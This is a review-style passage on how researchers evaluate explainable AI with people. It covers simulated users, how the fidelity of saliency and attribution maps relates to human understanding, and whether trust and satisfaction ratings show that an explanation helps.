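The researchers built four types of attribution: faithful, sparse (few features), robust (nearly the same for similar inputs), and both sparse and robust. They made the last three as faithful as those requirements allowed. They chose four of 18 simulated experiments to repeat with people, who diagnosed imaginary aliens. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, about ten for each explanation type in each experiment.

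The simulations had predicted 17 differences between explanation types. Seven were significant among all participants, and 13 among the better-performing half. Faithful attributions were best for detecting whether a decision had used a forbidden feature. People predicted the effect of a change better with robust attributions than with sparse ones, and the better-performing half did best with robust ones overall.

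Nofshin and colleagues never found that people did better with the explanation the simulation had ranked lower. This is only mildly reassuring, because each group had ten people and the one-sided tests could confirm a predicted difference but not a reversed one. The figure of 13 also makes the results look better than they were, because it covers only the better-scoring half of participants, who had worked out how to use the explanations and whom the researchers picked after seeing everyone's scores.

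The choice of test instances also helped. The team looked for cases in which the simulated user succeeded with the supposedly best explanation and failed with the others. They added some cases in which the type of explanation made no difference and some in which the best one failed, in case the simulation was wrong. Such a set can test whether a predicted effect occurs in people at all, but the size of the effect on these instances is weak evidence of its size on the average instance.

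Yang and colleagues took a different approach and modelled how people interpret a saliency map. They assume that people start by expecting the AI to label a photograph as they would. People then compare the map with the regions that they would highlight themselves for each possible label. By Bayes' rule,

belief in a label after seeing the map ∝ belief before × fit between the map and that label

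where the fit falls exponentially as the map becomes less similar to what people would draw. Suppose participants think there is a 70% chance that the AI said "toaster" and a 30% chance that it said "quill". If the map fits "quill" four times as well, their belief in "quill" rises to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7) = 63%.

To apply the model, the researchers collected drawings from 137 other people and measured initial beliefs using participants who saw no maps. The model's predictions closely followed the participants' accuracy across the 89 photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Some of this agreement comes from the initial beliefs, which were measured from people's answers to the same photographs. But the full model predicted answers significantly better than the initial beliefs alone, so the comparison with drawings improved the predictions.

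This model could help a researcher find photographs on which a map is likely to mislead people. It also saves work if she compares many explanation methods on the same photographs, because she can reuse the drawings. For new photographs, she would need to collect drawings and initial beliefs again.

Language models can also serve as simulated users, but Poché and colleagues found that they can often predict a classifier's outputs without any explanation. Researchers who screen explanation methods this way should therefore test at least one large difference between methods with human participants before relying on the ranking.

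### When the metric is wrong

All of these strategies depend on the quality of the score, because random noise in a metric makes the groups less different than they look. Suppose half of the variation in measured fidelity is noise, and the high and low groups differ by 0.4 on the metric. Their true fidelity differs by only about 0.2 on average, because some attributions got into each group by luck. If participants do equally well with both groups, the reason may be that the true difference in fidelity was too small.

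A systematic error in the metric is worse, since it can produce an effect unrelated to fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that exactly correct explanations got much lower faithfulness correlations on images with textured backgrounds than on images with black ones. A researcher who used that score to select "high-fidelity" explanations would mostly get images with plain backgrounds. Participants may find such images easier regardless of the explanations, and the researcher would wrongly credit the explanations for the better performance.

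To guard against selecting for something other than fidelity, a researcher can select examples with one metric and check the groups with another that removes features differently. She can also compare the groups on everything else she can measure, such as length, model confidence and how well people do without explanations. If people already do better on the high-fidelity group without explanations, the groups also differ in difficulty.

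Even if the metric is perfect, screening can also make participants more accurate than people who use the explanations in practice. In the bank's example, removing the 100 attributions with low fidelity raises participants' average accuracy from 0.74 to 0.77, and keeping only the high band raises it to 0.80. But a loan officer who still receives all 1,000 is no more accurate than before. Weighting can't correct for this, because the study has no data on the explanations it left out.

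The screened result is a fair forecast only if the bank applies the same filter and withholds every explanation that fails. Even then, the loan officer has to decide about those 100 applicants without an explanation, and they may be the ones for whom the network is least reliable. Researchers can partly address this by also showing participants a few randomly chosen rejected explanations and reporting those results separately. Ten would give only a rough estimate, but they would show whether participants notice that these explanations are bad or believe them.

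## Do explanations with higher fidelity help people understand the model?

Explanations with higher fidelity can help people understand the model, but there is less evidence for this than the popularity of fidelity metrics suggests. Most studies have compared existing explanation methods to see whether those with better fidelity scores helped people more, and most found little or no link. But those methods also differ in many other ways, so this section starts with an experiment that varied only fidelity.

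### An experiment with four levels of fidelity

Baer and colleagues, whose procedure the loan study borrowed, invented both the AI and its data so that they would know the correct explanation. Each curve was a random walk of 200 time points with a peak or a valley added to a stretch of 30 points. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and those with an added valley in Class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heatmap showed participants where to look, but not which class the curve belonged to.

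The researchers lowered fidelity by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the true one, keeping its size, colours and smoothness the same. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at only one fidelity level in the 20 practice trials and the 20 test trials. Someone guessing would get about half of the test predictions right.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the AI's rule correctly |
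|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and it also fell significantly from 85% to 70%. It hardly changed from 70% to 55%, where the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered meaningful. They interpret these results as evidence of a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which the heatmaps are no longer good enough to learn from.

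These results don't show where the threshold is, because the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by about 7 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Given the spread of scores in these two groups, an experiment would need about 125 people per group to reliably detect a 7-point loss.

The results may flatten simply because average accuracy at 70% fidelity was already within 5 points of guessing and had little room to fall. Accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%, so a steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit the four averages about as well as a threshold.

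### Who learned the rule?

Few people in the group with fully correct heatmaps scored near the group's 69% average. Of the 51 participants in this group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

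People who learned seem to have done so early. The average for the group shown fully correct heatmaps was clearly above chance by the seventh practice trial. The other groups' averages were never clearly above chance during practice.

Even the worst heatmaps were off by only about 14 of the 200 time points. A participant who already knew to look for a peak or a valley could probably have found many of them just beside the highlighted section. So the displaced heatmaps may have harmed understanding mainly by keeping people from learning what to look for.

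Predicting the AI and describing its rule were partly separate abilities. Of the 23 good predictors in the 100% group, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. In the 85% group, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of them predicted well. Some of this mismatch may come from the measure, since the shape of a curve is hard to put into words and a short answer is hard to classify. But some participants may have learned to use the heatmaps without forming a correct idea of what the AI did. Across all four groups, 23 people wrote only about the highlighting, not the curve underneath.

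Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the group that saw fully correct heatmaps, all five ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues cautiously suggest that ratings may reflect understanding only when the explanations are correct.

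This result was almost inevitable for the two lowest levels. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the observed standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5. Most of the differences between those participants were therefore due to chance, so no rating could have tracked them. The 85% group is better evidence because its members differed much more in skill, and their ratings still mostly did not reflect it.

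### Three saliency methods and seven metrics

The explanations in that experiment imitated the output of a real method. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three real methods on a neural network that classifies photographs. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of the image, LIME marks off whole segments, and Guided Backpropagation produces fine lines that mostly look like edges.

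The analysis covers 166 people, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from one method. In each of 12 trials, they studied three photographs of one class, such as ostriches, with their maps. They then estimated how often the network classifies that class correctly and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. The researchers also computed seven functional metrics for the maps. The best value in each row is in bold.

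| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Lower | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Energy pointing game | Higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
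| Participants' error in estimating accuracy | Lower | **18.1 points** | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Participants' wrong judgements of photographs | Lower | **37%** | 39% | 40% |

The first three metrics measure fidelity. Sparseness and entropy measure how concise a map is, and average sensitivity measures how much the map changes after a small change to the image. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's total importance that lies inside a box around the object.

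Guided Backpropagation led on four of the seven metrics, but people estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better only than LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the methods. Which method was best therefore depended on the kind of measure. Before collecting data, the team had predicted that Guided Backpropagation would lead to the highest ratings and the best human performance.

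Grad-CAM's lead over the other methods was only 2 to 3 points, and part of it may come from how the maps were displayed. The photograph was clearly visible under the Grad-CAM colours, faint behind the LIME maps, and absent from the Guided Backpropagation maps. Everyone could see the original photograph just above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could use the map without matching it to the original.

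### Can a better score go with worse understanding?

Kares and colleagues then looked within each method. They tested whether participants made better estimates for the classes whose maps had better scores. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 gave significant results, and seven of those ran in the unexpected direction:

| Metric | Better score, better estimates | Better score, worse estimates |
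|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Guided Backpropagation, LIME | None |
| Energy pointing game | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | None |
| Entropy | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Insertion | None | LIME |
| Monotonicity | None | Guided Backpropagation |
| Sparseness | None | Guided Backpropagation, LIME |
| Average sensitivity | None | Grad-CAM, LIME |

The results for sparseness may come from a reversed scale. Sparseness and entropy are both meant to measure how concise a map is, yet they rank the three methods in opposite orders. The researchers describe sparseness as a count of non-zero values, so lower means more concise. But their scores lie between 0 and 1, as they would on the Gini index, a common measure of sparseness on which *higher* means more concise. If they used the Gini index, both unexpected sparseness results become expected, and Guided Backpropagation led on five metrics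 instead of four.

For average sensitivity, the researchers suggest that people may be able to judge how well a map responds to the image if the map reacts to small changes. This explanation is hard to accept because participants never saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph.

The small number of classes is a problem for every result in the table, including the expected ones. Each group gave several hundred estimates, but for only 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 different values per method. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. Suppose people tend to guess that the network is right about 80% of the time. They will do well on classes where the true figure is near 80%. With so few classes, a metric is likely to be high for those classes by chance, and it will then appear to have helped people.

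The unexpected associations are therefore poor evidence that fidelity harms understanding. The team's broader conclusion, that these metrics can't replace a study with people, follows from the separate finding that the method with the best scores did not help people most.

### Earlier comparisons of explanation methods

Researchers often cite a few earlier studies as evidence that fidelity has little to do with usefulness. Some of these studies measured something else.

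Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most people also saw an explanation. On photographs of everyday things and animals, some of them deliberately altered to fool the classifier, the results were:

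| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% |

The maps in the fourth row came from a program with no access to the classifier, so they contained no information about the reasons for its predictions. People did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM. Participants could evidently judge most labels by looking at the photograph. When the photographs showed dog breeds, which few lay people know well, neither kind of attribution map improved accuracy, and Extremal Perturbation significantly reduced it.

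The team also correlated people's accuracy with three scores for the maps. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on the everyday photographs. Correlations for the other combinations of method and dataset were between −0.12 and 0.07. But all three scores measure the map's overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object, so they test plausibility more than fidelity.

Noise would also have lowered the measured correlation. Each method had about 30 users, who each judged 30 of the 450 photographs, so only about two people judged each photograph with each method. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 80% across photographs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even a score perfectly correlated with true accuracy would then have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the accuracy measured from two people. The correlation of 0.22 is still weak, but less so when the maximum is about 0.5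 instead of 1.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to testing fidelity. They recruited 1,150 people and used forward simulation, with the explanations hidden during the test. Their measure of usefulness was

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

For example, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves predicted 82.5% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 61.6% for people who had studied the same images without maps. The utility is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. They tested six attribution methods on three tasks:

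| Task | Highest utility | Methods significantly better than no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, where the classifier relied on the background | 1.34 | 3 of 6 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.13 | 3 of 6 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | None |

Fidelity, measured by deletion, did not predict which methods would help people. On the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. But each task gave only six data points, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. The results make a strong link unlikely, but they are consistent with either a moderate link or none.

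The researchers suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted, a participant still doesn't know whether their shape, colour or size made the difference. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The researchers did this analysis after the maps had failed, and the tasks also differ in other ways. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's 2024 thesis, takes the idea further with explanations that name the concepts a model has detected in a region.

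The same limitation may explain why so many participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment learned nothing from fully correct heatmaps. The heatmaps showed where the important stretch was, but participants had to work out for themselves that its shape decided the class.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, found more agreement when they gave people and a neural network the same task. They blacked out all but the most important 5% of each image and asked whether the remaining fragment matched a label such as "desert" or "lighthouse". They chose some of the fragments using Grad-CAM or another method, XRAI, and the rest using other people's eye movements or drawings.

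Fragments from the two explanation methods that were easy for people to classify were largely easy for the network too. Grad-CAM worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but badly for objects, and XRAI showed the opposite pattern. In the first experiment, the 24 participants needed 1.21 seconds for indoor scenes with XRAI and 0.94 seconds with Grad-CAM. Human and network performance diverged on the fragments that people chose.

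This is in effect a sufficiency test with human participants. It shows that pixels that are enough for the network can also be enough for a person. But participants were recognising deserts, not predicting the network's output, so the agreement is weak evidence that they understood the network.

### Explanations that are wrong about the world

If fidelity matters, explanations with very low fidelity should do noticeable harm. Several experiments have found that wrong explanations do such harm, but those explanations were wrong in a sense other than low fidelity.

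In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds, to identify bird species in photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. Each person saw three photographs for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation.

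When explanations consisted of similar photographs, correct ones made people more likely to replace their own wrong answer with the AI's right one, and the effect was larger for non-experts. It is unclear whether correct explanations also helped people reject wrong advice. The text says they did, but the reported coefficient is negative, which implies the opposite. That would also be plausible, since a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

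In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style with no help, with AI advice alone, or with AI advice and either correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered performance even though the advice they came with was correct. Participants who had seen them also did worse when they later classified buildings without the AI, and they had learned faulty reasoning about the styles. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also studied misleading explanations, using logic puzzles, in *Explanations considered harmful*.

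In the bird study, a written explanation counted as wrong if it contradicted a field guide, for example by describing a grey head on a species that doesn't have one. Such an explanation is false about the bird but could still be true of the model, if the model had mistakenly treated a grey head as evidence for that species. An explanation that matches the field guide, meanwhile, may have nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. These experiments therefore show that false statements about a subject mislead people who are trying to learn it, but not what happens when an explanation misrepresents the model.

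In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the simulated AI was always right, so what was true of the model was also true of the task. They propose varying these two kinds of truth separately in future. In a loan study, the bank's model could deduct points for an applicant's postcode, even though it has no bearing on whether she will repay. Some participants would see an explanation that mentions the postcode, and others would see a plausible one that cites income instead. The first group should predict the model's decisions better, and the second might make better lending decisions.

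### Why are the links so weak?

There are at least five possible reasons why fidelity scores and human performance don't match, and each calls for a different design:

| Possible reason | Example | Design that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The methods hardly differ in fidelity | Deletion scores of 0.127 for Grad-CAM and 0.128 for LIME | Set fidelity at known levels that are far apart |
| The methods also look different | Only Grad-CAM maps had a clear photograph behind them | Vary fidelity within one visual format |
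| People can solve the task by eye | Maps made without the classifier worked as well as Grad-CAM | Use unfamiliar data, and add a group without explanations and one with maps unrelated to the model |
| The metric is noisy or biased | Guided Backpropagation was best on deletion and worst on insertion | Use a model whose correct explanation is known |
| People can't use a correct explanation | Many participants stayed near chance with fully correct heatmaps | Keep fidelity at 100% and vary the format or the training |

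Baer and colleagues removed the first four problems and found a clear effect of fidelity. This suggests that one or more of those problems had been hiding the effect in the comparisons of real methods. Because the experiment removed all four together, we can't tell which. Researchers could test each problem separately by restoring one at a time, for example by repeating the experiment with photographs in place of curves.

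Fidelity metrics may be noisier than researchers assume. Müller and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which maps of human eye movements had higher fidelity to a neural network than maps from four explanation methods. The participants knew nothing about the network, though they may have looked at the same regions it used. The result still shows that a map made without examining the model can get a high fidelity score.

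Some of the fixes are easy. Anyone who repeats the comparison of Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME could print all three maps in the same colours over the same photograph. More classes would also help, because 12 are too few to link a metric to people's performance. Liedeker and colleagues had a similar problem with counterfactual explanations, because they had too few instances to detect modest relationships.

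The fifth reason is the most important for designers of explanations, because better fidelity can't fix it. Testing another group with fully correct heatmaps and one extra sentence, such as "look at the shape of the curve under the highlighting", would show how much of the failure came from the format. If most of that group predicted well, the original heatmaps were accurate but lacked guidance that readers needed.

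### What fidelity metrics are still good for

People are bad at noticing when an explanation is wrong about the model. In the group whose heatmaps overlapped with the true region by only 55%, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works, although the group predicted the AI's behavior barely better than chance. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that plausible saliency maps can mislead people in the same way. If users can't detect such errors, someone has to check for them another way, and functional metrics are the main option available.

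People often defend these metrics by arguing that fidelity is necessary for understanding, even if it isn't sufficient. The experiment with curves supports both parts of this claim for its own task, since many people failed with perfect heatmaps but nobody did really well with heatmaps at 70% or below. The claim is less convincing for decisions that people can make without the explanation. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, users often judged a label correctly even though the heatmap had missed the object, because they could see the answer in the photograph.

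However, unfaithful explanations can also do harm in such cases. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that they can make people doubt good outputs. A user who sees a strange heatmap next to a correct diagnosis cannot tell that the heatmap is at fault.

The case for fidelity is strongest in auditing and debugging, where the purpose is to find out what the model does. An auditor who asks whether a bank's model uses postcodes needs a true answer, whether or not loan applicants would find the explanation helpful. A map that highlighted the animal would have looked better for the classifier of huskies and wolves, but it would have hidden the model's reliance on the background.

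Kares and colleagues accept this argument and suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits because of its fidelity scores, although they call the evidence inconclusive. The method's maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which is a reason to be more doubtful than they are. An auditor should at least check that the maps change when the model does before relying on the method.

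Some audits don't require anyone to understand an explanation. A program could search the attributions for a million loan decisions and list every case in which the postcode contributed more than a set amount. How well that works depends on the fidelity of the attributions, and a study of lay people's predictions would be almost irrelevant. But if an auditor has to read the explanations and decide what the model is doing, she faces the same difficulty as the participants who looked at a correct heatmap and learned nothing from it.

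## Do trust and satisfaction ratings show that an explanation works?

Suppose loan officers' average trust in their bank's model rises from 3.4 to 3.9 when they see its attributions. This is evidence that the attributions work only if people tend to give higher ratings to explanations that are truer or that help them do something better. Many researchers nonetheless treat a high trust rating as a success in itself, and according to *Contextual Trust* (2023), many XAI researchers make trust a primary goal of their work.

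### Does a truer explanation earn more trust?

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to flag offensive tweets for a company with a classifier's help. The study used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The 3% classifier had the same design as the 97% one but learned from reversed labels. Some participants saw faithful explanations, which highlighted the four words in each tweet that most influenced the classifier. Others saw four random words highlighted, or no highlights.

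Each person judged one of ten sets of 15 tweets. The researchers drew sets at random and kept those that matched the test data in their share of offensive tweets and in the classifiers' accuracy. They then chose the ten whose words were distributed most like those in the training data. To check fidelity, they gave each classifier only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original label at least 97% of the time on average with faithful highlights, and 64% to 74% of the time with random ones. Guessing would match the original label 50% of the time.

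The table shows the average trust reported by the 286 participants in the analysis, about 32 for each combination:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Faithful highlights led to more trust than random ones only for the classifier with 76% accuracy. They never led to more trust than showing no highlights, and both kinds of highlight lowered trust in the best classifier.

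Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than fidelity does. The table as a whole supports this, but it includes a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time, which few companies would use. Between the two realistic classifiers, trust without highlights differed by 0.4 points. Trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy differed by the same amount between faithful and random highlights.

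The difference in fidelity between the explanations was also smaller for the best classifier. In the sets that participants saw, its random highlights reproduced the original label 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the classifier with 76% accuracy. In one set the figure was 93%, so the random highlights in that set did not have low fidelity.

The researchers also measured trust from behaviour. Participants labelled the tweets alone, then again with the classifier's answers in view. The researchers counted it as trust when someone changed a correct label to match the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, participants did this in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with no highlights, even though the group with no highlights had reported the most trust.

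This "observed trust" measures over-reliance, since it counts only cases where the classifier misled someone. It is also very noisy here, because the best classifier made about one mistake per set, which gave each participant roughly one chance to be misled. The 36% represents about 11 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results ambiguous and want further validation.

### A conflicting result from Sydney

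In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had 30 people predict students' grades from facts such as study time and absences. The explanations were LIME and SHAP charts, which the researchers edited by hand to either match (high fidelity) or contradict (low fidelity) a ranking of how much the model relied on each feature. All participants completed tasks with both kinds of chart and with no charts.

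Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between high-fidelity charts, low-fidelity charts and no chart. "Behaviour-based trust" was higher with either chart than with none (for SHAP, p = 0.003 for high fidelity and p < 0.001 for low), but did not differ significantly between high and low fidelity. The team also compared robust LIME charts, which change little when the input changes slightly, with unstable ones. Trust ratings were again similar, but behaviour-based trust was higher with the robust charts (p < 0.001).

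Wang and colleagues define behaviour-based trust as the share of appropriate decisions, which makes it a measure of accuracy. Someone who distrusts a chart and works out the right answer alone would score highly. Following wrong advice raises a person's score on Papenmeier and colleagues' measure but lowers it on Wang and colleagues'. Comparing the two behavioural results as if they measured the same thing would therefore be misleading.

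The ratings are easier to compare, and they conflict. Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier, but low-fidelity charts had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that the highlights were easier to recognize as implausible. Anyone can see that "the" is a poor reason to call a tweet offensive, but few people know whether travel time or family size matters more to a model of grades. If so, participants in the tweet study may have reacted to how sensible the highlights looked rather than to their fidelity. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend testing this with explanations that look meaningful but are not faithful.

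The Sydney study also had less chance of finding an effect. Each person completed only two tasks for each combination of chart type and fidelity level. The statistical test treated the three conditions as if different people had done them, which usually loses the main advantage of a within-subjects design. The study also defined fidelity using a ranking that described the model's behaviour across all students. A feature that matters on average may not matter for the student in the chart, so some "high-fidelity" charts may have explained the model's output incorrectly.

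Other studies are just as divided. Kulesza and colleagues found the lowest trust among people given explanations that were low in soundness, while Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between three saliency methods with different fidelity scores.

A true explanation can also reduce trust for a good reason. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani explained a biased model in two ways, one that revealed the bias and one that hid it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that people trusted the model almost ten times more with the misleading explanations.

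### How often do explanations raise trust?

In the survey by Rong and colleagues, eight papers found that explanations increased trust compared with no explanation or a placebo, and six could not confirm this. One of the eight found the increase only in observed trust, not in reported trust. One of the six, a study of self-driving cars, found that explanations raised trust when it used a simulation but not when it used footage of real roads. These counts are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

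Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in their meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI*, and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their own paper. At that correlation, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The benefits for performance seem to be small too. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis covering 7,706 participants, found that people performed only slightly better when AI advice came with explanations than when it came without them. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

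A model's accuracy often has a clearer effect on trust than its explanations do. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had people estimate jail sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. Participants trusted the more accurate model significantly more, and the trust they reported in it grew over the session. Making the explanations more human-like did not generally change trust.

### Do people perform better with the explanations they prefer?

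Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right on 75% of the meals.

In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for real use, in which they saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

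| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

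In the proxy task, people trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. When they made the decisions, they trusted and preferred explanations that showed ingredients, but they caught significantly more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. A designer who relied on the ratings from the decision task would have picked the explanation with which people missed more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

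They suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, so people favour the ones that need less thought. When people make their own decisions, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up fits this account: when 11 people thought aloud while making the decisions, which probably made them pay more attention, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task.

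The study shows only that participants' ratings did not predict which explanation helped with the AI's errors. Neither explanation was much better overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so overall accuracy was about 74% with the similar meals and 73% with the ingredients, which was not a significant difference. The study also compared only one pair of explanations, which is too few to show how often people rate the less helpful explanation higher.

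Trust ratings and accuracy were both higher with explanations than with recommendations alone. Trust was 3.56 versus 3.17, and accuracy was 74% versus 68%. This part of the evidence is weaker because the comparison group had only 19 people and the statistical test treated each of their answers as independent. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the AI alone.

### A placebo that people like just as much

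Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used deliberately empty explanations to test ratings. Their 189 participants chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age. One group also received actionable explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher. A second group received placebic explanations, which might state only that claiming at 70 brings the person the most money. A third group received no explanation. Everyone then solved ten new cases without help.

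| | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Actionable explanations | 2.52 years |
| No explanation | 2.87 years |
| Placebic explanations | 3.05 years |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = 0.07), but its bonus payments were significantly higher (p = 0.04). Answers that were off by four years or more earned no bonus.

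Satisfaction with the AI agent was almost identical for the two kinds of explanation. The researchers could rule out a gap of half a point on the seven-point scale, but only narrowly (p = 0.048). The actionable group gave somewhat higher ratings for how much the explanations had helped them understand the cases, but the researchers could show neither a difference nor equivalence. Asking about understanding may therefore be a better way to detect an empty explanation than asking about satisfaction with the agent, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

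### Do people who give higher ratings perform better?

Even if ratings don't distinguish between two explanations, they could still identify which people have learned something. Shymanski and colleagues tested this by correlating each person's ratings with their errors. Silva, Schrum and colleagues ran the same test for question-answering in their 2022 paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (not the 2020 review with the same main title).

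In Silva and colleagues' main study, 286 participants answered common-sense questions about imaginary people with advice from a virtual robot. The advice was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, such as a counterfactual, a decision tree, similar cases or probability scores, and an eighth group saw none. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study could not test fidelity. Participants rated explainability on 30 statements and trust on Jian and colleagues' scale.

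In the table, a positive correlation means that people who gave higher ratings performed better:

| Study | Rating | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Explainability | 0.15 |
| Silva and colleagues | Trust | About 0.15 |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.39 |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Explanatory power of the agent | 0.32 |
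| Shymanski and colleagues | Satisfaction with the agent | 0.07 (not significant) |

Participants gave the ratings behind the two highest correlations after the test, in which they saw their error and bonus for every answer. Someone who had just earned a good bonus had an obvious reason to say the practice had prepared her well. To find out whether people can sense what they have learned, researchers would need to collect the ratings before showing any results. Baer and colleagues, who gave no feedback during their test, found a link mainly in the group with fully correct explanations.

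In Silva and colleagues' study, rated explainability correlated much more strongly with trust (0.56) than with accuracy. They conclude that a more explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy. However, trust did not differ significantly between the eight groups, even though people rated counterfactuals as significantly more explainable than no explanation. The correlation could exist because some people rate everything generously.

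The survey ratings support this suspicion, because people seem to rate explanations favourably even when they have seen none. The group without explanations averaged 158 out of 210 on the explainability survey, or about 5.3 out of 7 per statement, although many of the statements were about explanations. The group with probability scores averaged only 145.

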